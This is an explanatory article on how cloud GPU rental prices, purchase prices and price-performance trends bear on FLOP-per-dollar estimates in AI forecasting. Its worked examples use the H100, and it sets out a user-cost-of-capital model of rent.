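# Cloud rental prices, hardware price-performance and FLOP per dollar in AI forecasting

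## Buying a chip, renting an hour and measuring FLOP per dollar

Anyone who needs a large amount of computing can buy chips and the servers that hold them, or pay a cloud provider for time on its machines. The *Summary of final decision* (2025) from the CMA, the UK's competition authority, which closed its investigation of the cloud market, defines cloud services as shared computing that customers use on demand without owning the underlying hardware and software. The business dates from about 2006, when Amazon opened its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) traced AWS's posted prices back to 2009 in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*. The product that matters most for AI is what they call infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent processing, storage and networking and run their own software on them.

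People who forecast AI need a price for computation to convert a budget in dollars into an amount of computing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, has a module for this conversion. It takes a path of investment in dollars and returns a stock of "effective compute", which counts improvements in software as well as added hardware. Forecasters can use either the price of buying chips or the price of renting them in the cloud. The two prices can give different estimates of the cost of computation today, and the gap between estimates will be larger in ten years if the prices diverge.

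### What a chip does in a second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Chip makers usually write this speed as "FLOPS", which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many similar calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same parallel arithmetic also suits neural networks. Most of the numbers below are based on the H100, a data-centre GPU whose design NVIDIA (2022) described at its launch. Only two of the 66 processing clusters in its faster version can run graphics programs. A chip-hour is the use or rental of one such chip for one hour.

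A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits it uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16, with less precision but roughly the same range. FP8 uses eight, which halves the storage and doubles the speed compared with 16-bit formats. For the faster H100, NVIDIA lists a peak of 67 teraFLOPS in FP32, 1,979 in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8. The BF16 and FP8 figures come from special circuits for multiplying matrices and assume sparsity, a mode that doubles the rate by skipping a regular pattern of zeros in the network. Most training runs do not use it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a German university's guide for users of its cluster, says to halve the figures when sparsity is off. That leaves about 989 teraFLOPS in BF16, or nearly 10^15 FLOP/s.

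Dividing the largest figure on NVIDIA's list by the price of the chip gives 59 times as much computation per dollar as dividing the FP32 figure by the same price. Any comparison over time therefore has to use the same number format throughout, because a change of format can outweigh every other difference.

These are all peak figures. Real programs achieve less because arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory and results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a program achieves, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a large training run.

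### How providers sell time

Cloud providers rent out computing time on instances, which are virtual machines with fixed amounts of processing power, memory and storage. For ordinary computing, the unit is the virtual CPU, or vCPU. On most machines one vCPU is one thread, a stream of instructions that a processor core can run alongside another. AWS's *CPU options for Amazon EC2 instances* gives the example of a machine with two cores and two threads per core, which the customer rents as four vCPUs. On such a machine one vCPU is half a core, so comparing its rent with the price of a whole core in a purchased server makes renting look half as expensive as it is.

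The rental price of a GPU can cover more than the chip, and what it covers can vary even within one company. Amazon's standard H100 machine has eight chips, along with the CPUs, memory and networking that support them, and its price per chip-hour is the price of the whole machine divided by eight. Google also includes the host machine in its H100 prices. For older GPUs, though, Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the price of the chip alone, and Google charges for the machine separately.

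The terms of the sale matter as much as the machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* sets out the main ones:

- On-demand time has no commitment, and AWS bills it by the second.
- Reserved time requires a commitment of one or three years, either to a particular type of machine or to a certain spend per hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2* puts the saving at up to 72 percent.
- Spot time is spare capacity at a discount, which suits only work that can survive an interruption.

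AWS also sells GPU time in prepaid blocks. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* describes these as lasting from one day to several weeks and bookable up to eight weeks ahead.

How far apart these terms can lie is clear from one Google machine with eight H100s, in one location (Iowa). The company IntuitionLabs, in *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), an article it last updated in October 2026, took the prices from Google's own list. Divided by eight, they are:

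| Term | What the customer accepts | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Nothing | $11.06 |
| One-year commitment | Paying for a year | $7.67 |
| Spot | Google may take the machine back | $6.29 |
| Calendar booking | Fixed dates | $5.20 |
| Three-year commitment | Paying for three years | $4.86 |
| Flexible start | Waiting until capacity is free | $4.79 |

The most expensive hour on the same chip costs 2.3 times as much as the cheapest. Spot pricing is not the cheapest option. Google Cloud advertises spot discounts of 60 to 91 percent on most machines but warns of smaller ones on its H100 line, and here the discount is 43 percent. Microsoft's spot discount on a comparable machine was 82 percent on the same date. Commitment discounts seem to vary less between chips. Google takes 37 percent off for one year and 55 percent off for three on the V100, a much older NVIDIA chip, compared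 with 31 and 56 percent on the H100.

Large customers often pay none of these prices. The CMA's *Committed spend agreements working paper* (2024) describes private contracts in which a customer promises a minimum spend over several years in return for a percentage discount. Amazon writes them into a Private Pricing Addendum, and Microsoft calls its version the Azure Consumption Commitment. Free credits can increase the discount. In the CMA's worked example, a customer who commits £1 million at a 10 percent discount and also receives £100,000 in credits gets an effective discount of 19 percent. A price series built from public lists will therefore tend to overstate what the biggest buyers pay, and because the terms are mostly confidential, outsiders can only guess by how much.

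Prices also vary by location. In October 2026, AWS charged $6.88 per H100-hour on demand in Virginia and $8.60 in Northern California, 25 percent more. These gaps do not always last. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed prepaid H100 time at about 10 percent more in the United States than elsewhere, but IntuitionLabs found that by October AWS was charging the same prepaid rate everywhere.

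Rental prices also depend on the kind of provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, large general clouds that rent out GPUs among hundreds of other services. Neoclouds, such as Lambda, Nebius and CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent GPUs. In October 2026 the hyperscalers' on-demand list prices for an H100-hour ran from about $7 to $12, and those three neoclouds asked about $4 to $6 per H100-hour on their eight-chip machines.

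### One H100, bought and rented

Suppose an H100 costs $30,000, within the $25,000 to $40,000 range that IntuitionLabs cites. At 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, its hardware price-performance is about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. To compare this speed per dollar with a rental price, we have to assume how long the chip will run.

Four years without a break is 35,064 hours, or 1.26 × 10^8 seconds. The chip can do 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so each dollar of the purchase price buys 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The rental calculation needs no assumption about the chip's lifetime. The chip does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so at $2 an hour each dollar buys 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

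| | Cost per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar at 100% utilisation | FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase at $30,000, four years' use | $0.86 (chip only) | 4.2 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $2.00 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 7.2 × 10^17 |
| Rent at $4 an hour | $4.00 | 9.0 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 |

The general form is short. Let F be the peak speed in FLOP/s, u the utilisation, p the hourly rent, K the purchase price and H the hours of use. Then:

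FLOP per dollar of rent = 3,600 × F × u / p

FLOP per dollar of hardware = 3,600 × F × u × H / K

Dividing the second line by the first gives the rent-to-hardware ratio, p × H / K, which is the hourly rent divided by the purchase price per hour of use. The ratio is 2.3 at $2 an hour and 4.7 at $4. Speed and utilisation greatly affect how much computation a dollar buys, but they cancel out of this ratio as long as the owner and the renter run their programs equally well.

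The result depends on the hours of use, which are the weak point in the calculation. At $2 an hour, the ratio is about 1.8 if the chip lasts three years and 3.5 if it lasts six. An owner who uses the chip for only 43 percent of those four years pays as much for the hardware per useful hour as a renter pays at $2. At $4, the break-even is 21 percent. At the same prices, it can therefore make sense for a laboratory that trains around the clock to buy and for a university group with two deadlines a year to rent.

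The same arithmetic helps compare products that share a name. The version of the H100 that plugs into a standard server slot is about a quarter slower than the one in the table. In October 2026, the neocloud Runpod listed the slower chip at $2.89 an hour and the faster one at $3.99. At full BF16 speed, without sparsity, the slower chip provides 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and the faster one 8.9 × 10^17. The slower chip therefore costs 28 percent less per hour but provides only about 5 percent more computation per dollar.

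### Why the ratio is not the profit

The $0.86 hardware cost covers only the chip. The other $1.14 of a $2 rent has to cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity, staff, a return on the money tied up, and the cost of hours that nobody rents. Much of the confusion about cloud prices comes from treating the whole $1.14 as profit.

Unsold hours raise the hardware cost of each hour sold. Occupancy is the share of a provider's available chip-hours that customers pay for. It differs from utilisation because a chip that is rented but left idle still counts as occupied. If occupancy falls from 100 to 60 percent, the hardware cost per hour sold rises from $0.86 to $1.43, excluding electricity.

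The markup is the rent divided by the provider's full cost per hour sold. If the full cost were $1.60, a rent of $2 an hour would give a markup of 1.25, although the rent-to-hardware ratio is 2.3. If the full cost were $2.20, the provider would lose money on every hour sold, even though the rent-to-hardware ratio would still be 2.3.

In a common version of the buy-or-rent comparison, IntuitionLabs calculates that a chip rented non-stop at $3 an hour costs about $2,160 a month, so the rent adds up to the purchase price in one to two years. This is another form of the rent-to-hardware ratio. It is useful to a customer who is thinking of buying, though IntuitionLabs rightly adds that owners also pay for power and facilities. It is very weak evidence about the provider's profit. The ratio and the provider's markup can also move separately, since higher electricity prices can raise the ratio without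 changing the markup, while a chip shortage can raise both.

### Level and trend

Whether renting costs more than buying is a question of level. Whether the two prices change at the same rate is a question of trend, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Since FLOP per dollar of rent equals FLOP per dollar of hardware divided by the ratio, the growth rates are related in a simple way:

growth in FLOP per dollar of rent = growth in FLOP per dollar of hardware − growth in the ratio

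(This is exact for continuously compounded rates.) A constant ratio of 100 would make renting very expensive but would not change the trend. A small ratio that changes over time distorts a projection more. If hardware price-performance doubles while the ratio rises from 2 to 3, a dollar spent on renting buys only a third more computation than before.

Rental prices can change while the hardware stays the same. In June 2025 AWS cut its on-demand price for the H100 by 44 percent (AWS, *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025), which raised FLOP per dollar of on-demand rent by 79 percent. A hardware series that records each chip once, at its launch price, would not include this change.

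AWS's prepaid price for the same eight-chip machine rose by 52 percent instead. It was $31.46 an hour in Ohio in March 2025, according to a worked example from AWS, and $47.76 by October 2026. Microsoft's on-demand list price for its own eight-H100 machine had meanwhile not changed since December 2023. The price of renting an H100 therefore fell sharply, rose sharply or stayed the same, depending on the list. Finding a trend in rents requires holding the chip, the region and the terms of sale fixed, and comparing each rent with the chip's purchase price at the same date.

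## What an hour of rental should cost in theory

The rent that a given hardware price would justify is a baseline for judging whether actual rents have tracked hardware prices. Suppose a machine costs $40,000, providers compete freely, and none earns more than a normal return. Economists usually calculate the rent from the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning the machine. It consists of the return on the money tied up plus the machine's loss in value. Economists developed this approach for industrial equipment. Dale Jorgenson set out the idea in 1963, and he and Robert Hall used it in 1967 to study how taxes affect investment.

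### Buy, rent out, resell

A set of lecture notes, *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, derives the rent from a choice between two investments. Someone with P dollars can put the money in a bank at interest rate r. Or they can buy a machine for P, rent it out for a year and sell it. Over the year the machine wears out at a rate δ, which costs the owner δP, and the price of such machines changes by ΔP. If one choice paid better, investors would move into it until the advantage disappeared. So the two must pay the same:

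rP = rent − δP + ΔP

and therefore

rent = (r + δ)P − ΔP

For many kinds of equipment ΔP is small, and the notes set it to zero for simplicity. For computers it is large and negative, so it adds to the rent. If a $40,000 machine suffers no wear but loses $12,800 of its value in a year because better machines have appeared, the owner needs $16,800 in rent to match a bank that pays 10 percent. That covers the $12,800 loss and the $4,000 in interest the bank would have paid.

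A company that uses its own chips bears the same cost without paying rent. *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson and Siebert, 1968) treats such a company as renting equipment from itself, at an implicit price that includes gains and losses in the equipment's value. An AI laboratory that buys its chips can avoid a provider's markup but still loses money as the chips fall in value.

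### The hourly formula

Adding running costs and unsold hours to the user cost gives the competitive rent per chip-hour:

hourly rent = [K × (r + d) / 8,760 + c] / o

Here K is the installed cost per chip, including its share of the server and network. r is the cost of capital, and d is the annual rate at which the chip loses value through wear and falling prices. A year has 8,760 hours. c is the cost of energy and operations in dollars per hour, and o is occupancy.

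This example assumes an installed cost of $40,000, a 10 percent annual cost of capital, a 32 percent annual loss of value, $0.30 an hour for energy and operations, and 80 percent occupancy. The cost of capital and the loss of value together come to $40,000 × 0.42 = $16,800 a year, or $1.92 an hour. Energy and operations raise the total to $2.22. Because customers pay for only 80 percent of the hours, the rent has to be $2.22 / 0.8, or about $2.77 an hour, to cover these costs.

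Halving the value loss to 16 percent, with everything else unchanged, lowers the capital cost to $1.19 an hour and the rent to about $1.86. The rent is a third lower only because the owner expects the chip to hold its value for longer, since its purchase price and performance are the same.

The markup is exactly 1 in both cases, but the rent-to-hardware ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.6. Both ratios use the installed cost spread over four years of continuous use.

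### What goes into each term

The cost of capital is an average of what lenders charge and what shareholders expect. Simple cost estimates often omit it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of running AI models, divides the purchase price by the hours in the depreciation period and adds power and 3 percent a year for maintenance, but includes no return on the money invested. Omitting that return in the example above would lower the rent by $0.57, or about a fifth.

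Value loss is the largest term and the least certain. The 32 percent comes from an assumption in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). To spread the cost of chips over training runs, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues reduced a chip's value by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the growth of GPU price-performance at 32-bit precision. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is a continuous rate of 0.14 × 2.303, or 32 percent a year. Over a full year the chip loses only 28 percent of its value, because the rate applies to a shrinking amount. Using 28 percent in the formula gives $2.54 instead of $2.77. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro warn in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (2004) that converting from continuous time to whole years is a poor approximation when values fall as fast as they do for computers.

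They compared 3,112 resale prices of personal computers from 1990 to 2001 with the prices of the same models when new. The cost of replacing a machine with an equally good new one fell by 32 percent a year. Further obsolescence, such as an inability to run current software, reduced a machine's value by about 8 percent a year, and age itself by only 3 percent. The machines could still do nearly everything they had done when new, but buyers could get the same computing power for less.

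*GATE* also uses a depreciation rate of about 30 percent a year, but bases it on failures among the 18,688 GPUs of the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average. The match with 32 percent is a coincidence. The failure rate is the one needed to track how much computation a stock of chips can still do, while rent has to cover the chips' loss of market value, which occurs even if they all keep working. If both rates applied in full to the same chip, they would add up to 62 percent and the rent would be $4.48. Cottier and colleagues ignored failures because the effect looked small next to hardware progress.

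Resale prices provide a rough check. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a computing cluster built from discarded parts, collected eBay listings up to March 2026. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, had fallen from about $12,000 to $1,900, a continuously compounded decline of 32 percent a year. The older V100 had fallen from about $10,000 to $60, or 65 percent a year. These prices are for loose chips, and a chip already installed in a powered data centre is probably worth much more.

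Energy is easier to estimate. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's maximum power by the share it draws on average, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. If a chip and its share of the server draw an average of 1 kilowatt, the allowance is 1.2 and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, an hour's power costs about $0.10. That would leave $0.20 of the example's $0.30 for staff, space and repairs.

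Occupancy divides everything, including energy. This slightly overstates the cost, since an idle chip draws less power than a busy one.

This result is in line with at least one recent estimate. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of contracts between AI companies and clouds, puts capital and hosting at $2.40 per busy GPU-hour before energy, with a range of $1.90 to $3.40. In the example, capital accounts for $2.40 of the $2.77.

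### When rent is proportional to purchase price

Forecasters who use hardware prices as a stand-in for rents assume, usually without saying so, that the two are proportional. Dividing the formula by K shows what that requires:

rent / K = [(r + d) / 8,760 + c / K] / o

The right-hand side stays constant if the cost of capital, expected value loss and occupancy are stable, other costs change in proportion to the price of hardware, and competition keeps the markup steady. The table changes one of these at a time.

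| Change from the example | Rent per chip-hour | Change in rent | Rent-to-hardware ratio, four years' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.77 | – | 2.4 |
| Cost of capital of 15% instead of 10% | $3.06 | +10% | 2.7 |
| Value loss of 16% instead of 32% | $1.86 | −33% | 1.6 |
| Occupancy of 60% instead of 80% | $3.70 | +33% | 3.2 |
| Energy and operations of $0.60 instead of $0.30 | $3.15 | +14% | 2.8 |
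| Installed cost of $20,000 instead of $40,000 | $1.57 | −43% | 2.8 |
| Markup of 1.25 instead of 1 | $3.47 | +25% | 3.0 |

Interest adds much less to the rent than the chip's loss of value does. A five-point rise in interest rates would add 10 percent to the rent, though the same rise would be severe for an owner of office buildings. Hall and Jorgenson's formula accounts for taxes by multiplying the capital cost by (1 − investment tax credit) / (1 − tax rate). A 10 percent credit would lower the example's rent to $2.53 without changing the chip's list price.

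Constant expected obsolescence is the condition most likely to fail. If owners come to expect faster progress, they need more rent per dollar of hardware, so today's chips immediately become more expensive to rent. A permanent rise in the expected rate of progress from 16 to 32 percent a year raises the ratio of rent to hardware price by about half. That cancels a little over a year of progress at the new rate, after which rents and hardware prices fall together again.

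Prices for long contracts give some idea of how fast people in the market expect rents to fall. Ornn, a company that publishes GPU price indexes, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that a five-year contract for an H100 costs 60 percent as much per hour as a one-month contract. For the older A100, the figure is 80 percent. If expected falls in rent explained the whole discount, the H100's rent would fall by roughly 23 percent a year and the A100's by 9 percent. The expected falls are probably smaller, because customers also get a discount for committing. These are analysts' estimates, not prices at which anyone has offered to trade, but they suggest that 32 percent is too high for some chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the neocloud CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run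 into 2029.

Lower occupancy raises the rent a provider needs, but empty machines usually mean that customers won't pay it. The formula gives the rent at which a new chip is worth buying. A provider that has already bought too many chips may have to accept less.

Rent falls more slowly than hardware cost because cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of electricity and staff. When the installed cost halves, the rent falls by only 43 percent. After four halvings, the hardware would cost $2,500, or 94 percent less, and the rent would be $0.52, or 81 percent less. Energy and operations would account for most of that remaining rent. The gap would be smaller if chips instead became faster at the same price, because each dollar of running costs would then buy more computation too.

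In 2024 the investor David Cahn, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, argued that GPU data centres lack the pricing power of railways. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge what they like, but anyone with money can build another data centre. New entrants keep doing so, and Cahn expects prices to fall to marginal cost, as they often do for airlines. That could remove any markup, but it would also push prices below the competitive rent in the formula, because the marginal cost of one more hour on an installed chip is mostly electricity. Providers that charged only that would never recover the $40,000 and would eventually stop buying chips. A price war can therefore break the link between rental prices and hardware prices, as a monopoly can.

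### Old chips beside new ones

The formula describes a new chip. The rent for an old one depends on what else customers can rent.

Suppose a new chip costs the same $40,000 to install and the same $0.30 an hour to run, but does twice the work. If anyone can get one, competition holds its rent at $2.77. Nobody will then pay more than half of that, $1.39, for an hour on the old chip, whatever its owner paid for it. More generally, where w is the useful work a chip does in an hour:

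old rent / old w = new rent / new w

In theory, chips of different generations should rent for the same price per unit of useful work. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, gets the same pattern from a model in which each year's computers are better than the last. In that model, at any one time, rents decline with a machine's age at the rate at which technology improves. If this holds, we can measure how fast rented computation is getting cheaper by tracking one chip's rent over several years, even when newer chips do most of the world's work.

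When the rent halves to $1.39 an hour, the old chip's value falls by more than half. At 80 percent occupancy, the owner takes in $1.11 for each hour of the year and still spends $0.30. The income left from the hardware is $0.81, down 58 percent from $1.92. At the same cost of capital and rate of value loss, the chip would now be worth about $16,900.

Whelan added this kind of running cost to the model to explain why firms scrap computers that still work. An owner retires a machine once its earnings no longer cover the cost of supporting it, and its value falls faster as retirement approaches. The resale prices in *DumpsterCluster* show this acceleration.

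It also means that the worked example may use 32 percent for two different rates, the fall in rents and the fall in the chip's value. Suppose rents fall at 32 percent because chips improve that fast, while running costs stay at $0.30 and occupancy at 80 percent. The rent must then start at about $3.37 for the owner to recover $40,000 with a 10 percent return. The owner retires the chip after just under seven years, when the rent has fallen to $0.38, and the chip's value falls at a rate of 42 percent a year from the start. If Cottier and colleagues' rate measures hardware progress, $2.77 is too low.

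Useful work is harder to define than FLOP, partly because two slow machines can't always replace one fast one. Geske and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a 400-megahertz processor and so can't run on two 200-megahertz computers. *Agora* (2025), a proposal to charge for GPU resources separately, found that programs on the same hardware at the same hourly rate differed by a factor of up to 45 in their use of individual resources. The relative value of two chips therefore depends on what the renter is running.

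*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures on GPU rents. Their standard unit is an H100 running in a 16-bit format for one hour, and preset coefficients convert other chips into it, but the contracts track rents for the H100 and the newer B200 separately.

Ornn's figures allow a direct test of the benchmark. Ornn divided each chip's market rent on 1 September 2026 by how fast the chip produces tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. If the benchmark held, each column would show the same cost for every chip.

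| Chip | Cost per million output tokens, Llama-2-70B | Cost per million output tokens, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

These costs assume that the renter keeps each chip fully busy. On Llama-2-70B, the three older chips have fairly similar costs, but the B200 is 38 percent cheaper than the H100. On gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its network for each token, the oldest chip is the cheapest. Some of the spread may be measurement error, since Ornn estimated the A100's speed on Llama-2-70B and took the A100 and H100 results on gpt-oss-120b from different software set-ups. The B200's advantage is harder to explain this way. If anyone could have rented a B200 at that price, H100 owners would have had to cut their rents by more than a third to keep customers who run models like Llama-2-70B.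 A shortage of B200s is a likely explanation for why they didn't.

### When chips are scarce

The competitive formula assumes that providers can add chips whenever the rent makes it worthwhile, but in the short run the number of chips is fixed. If customers want more hours at the current price than those chips can supply, the rent rises until enough customers drop out. It settles at what the last customer to get an hour is willing to pay.

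*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) calculates prices in a small model of three data centres that run a language model on H100s and share a power grid. With enough capacity, a million tokens of conversation in one region cost $0.007, almost all of it for energy. When 60 percent of the GPUs at the local site fail, the price at the busiest hour rises 57-fold to $0.40, although electricity there becomes slightly cheaper. The customers who drop out mainly have non-urgent batch jobs. The system serves all of those jobs in normal conditions and 72 percent after the failure, and these customers' bids set the value of a GPU-hour for everyone else.

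Pyltsov and Zeng point out that such a price doesn't recover the cost of the chips. When capacity is ample, it covers only energy. If providers charged this way, they would have to earn back their investment in the hours or years when chips were scarce, so a rent well above the cost formula at one moment doesn't by itself prove excess profit. For investors to keep buying chips, they only need to expect rents to equal the user cost on average.

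Scarcity also changes what existing chips are worth. An asset is worth the income its owner expects from it, discounted to the present:

value of a chip = sum over future years of [8,760 × (occupancy × rent − running cost)] / (1 + r)^years

Suppose customers and providers learn that a shortage will double the $2.77 rent for one year, and that the rent will then return to its old path. Each chip will earn about $19,400 extra, worth about $18,500 after discounting. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to $58,500 for a chip that is ready to run now, even though making it costs no more than before. In this case the higher rent raises the hardware price, whereas in the cost formula the hardware price determines the rent.

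If the manufacturer raises the purchase price during a shortage, it gets much of the extra money from scarcity, and the provider's markup may barely change. If it holds the price and rations deliveries, the gain goes to whoever receives the chips. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 before the 2023 shortage and over $40,000 during it, and NVIDIA's share of the high-end market at more than 80 percent.

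A shortage need not raise rents and chip prices by the same proportion. In the one-year shortage above, the rent doubles but the chip's value rises by only 46 percent, because most of its income comes in normal years. The ratio of rent to hardware price, both at current prices, therefore rises by 37 percent. If buyers expected the shortage to last longer, the two increases would be closer, and the ratio could look stable even though scarcity had raised both prices.

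Older chips help separate the two directions of causation, because a rise in their rents can't be caused by what their owners paid years ago. Between March and September 2026, Ornn's index of A100 rents rose by 20 percent, as part of a wider rise that year. Over the same period, occupancy went from 74 to 90 percent, which on its own would have cut the cost of each hour sold by 18 percent, and the number of A100s on offer grew by 13 percent. A rise in rents despite more supply and lower unit costs is hard to explain except by stronger demand.

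## How fast purchased hardware has improved per dollar

To judge whether rents have followed hardware, we need to know how fast hardware price-performance has improved, and published estimates differ a lot. At the slowest rate below, FLOP/s per dollar would grow by a factor of about 4 in ten years, and at the fastest by a factor of more than 50. Progress has probably sped up, but the estimates also differ in what they count as a price, a chip and an operation.

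### Estimates from 2017 and 2022

In 2017 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether the computation a dollar could buy was still growing tenfold about every four years, as it had over the previous quarter-century. The group collected launch prices and peak speeds for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia, and tracked the highest FP32 performance per dollar. On its chart, that figure had risen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. This is a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, or only 15 to 26 percent a year.

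AI Impacts compared this with archived lists of cost-effective GPUs from Passmark, which publishes benchmark results. Passmark measures speed with its own test and gives the price at the time of the list, which for an older GPU may be well below the launch price. The highest values for performance per dollar fluctuated in a way that suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile, which doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12. The trend was therefore much the same whether AI Impacts used launch prices and peak speeds or later prices and measured speeds.

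The data were still poor. AI Impacts warned that it had found mistakes by checking results that seemed implausible, so any remaining mistakes would tend to make the results look plausible. It left cloud computing out of the trend because renting looked much more expensive than buying.

Five years later, Epoch AI compiled a much larger sample of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It merged two existing datasets, of 223 and 413 GPUs, and removed duplicates and GPUs from before 2006, which could not yet do general-purpose computing. Across the sample, FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew 33 percent a year.

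Epoch AI also estimated doubling times for two smaller groups of GPUs. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that had appeared in papers on milestone machine learning models, though the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years is wide enough to include the general trend. Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories spending more on top GPUs over time, which would raise the group's average even if the chips on sale improved no faster. For the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

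Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years best described the whole period. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* still gave this as the current rate in January 2025, after a much better generation of chips had gone on sale.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

The 2022 study gives every GPU the same weight, whether a million people bought it or nobody did. In 2026 Epoch AI measured what buyers actually got for their money. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated:

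performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The result is an average weighted by spending. If buyers spend $1 billion on a chip that scores 1 and $3 billion on a chip that scores 2, the quarter's average is 1.75.

Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, rather than as plain FLOP/s. Without sparsity, the H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. Multiplying by the number of bits gives about 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations per second in both cases. At a price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

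This adjustment stops a chip from looking twice as good merely because its maker quotes a speed in a smaller format. It also assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one. If a laboratory learns to train equally good models in 8 bits, it gets twice as many useful operations from the same H100, but Epoch AI's series does not change. Results also still differ between formats after the adjustment. The H100's FP32 speed times 32 is less than a seventh of its 16-bit speed times 16, because the chip's matrix circuits don't accelerate FP32 to a comparable degree.

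In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to about 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend and found that it grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The faster growth coincided with the arrival of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100. Customers mostly buy Blackwell as the GB200 and GB300. The averages and shares below are derived from Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

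| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

At the end of 2025 the GB200 scored 1.76 and the GB300 scored 2.33, so most of the rise came from buyers switching from H100s to chips that were about twice as good per dollar. Buyers can make a switch like this only once per chip generation. In the last quarter of 2025, when most of the switch was complete, the average rose by only 2 to 3 percent.

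The 49 percent annual rate therefore describes neither half of the period well. It also depends on using a fitted trend, which rises threefold between the first and last quarters. The quarterly figures themselves rise 2.5-fold, or 40 percent a year. The exact number should be treated with caution because the data cover only 12 quarters and one change of hardware generation.

A longer comparison gives some support for a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation as the P100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2016, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also about 49 percent a year over nine years, although the comparison covers only one pair of chips.

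The series ends just before Nvidia's move from Blackwell to its successor, Vera Rubin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, covers Vera Rubin's first large quarter of sales, which ended in October 2026. The new chips could bring another jump in performance per dollar, depending on what customers pay for them.

### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the estimates on one scale. The last column assumes that each rate continues for ten years, though the data are not enough to establish that any of them will.

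| Estimate | What it follows | Doubling time | Growth a year | Ten-year increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best value, FP32 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 15 to 26% | 4 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value each month, FP32 | 2.95 years | 26% | 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.46 years | 33% | 17 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in machine learning, FP32 | 2.07 years | 40% | 28 times |
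| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average purchase, bit-adjusted | 1.7 years | 49% | 54 times |

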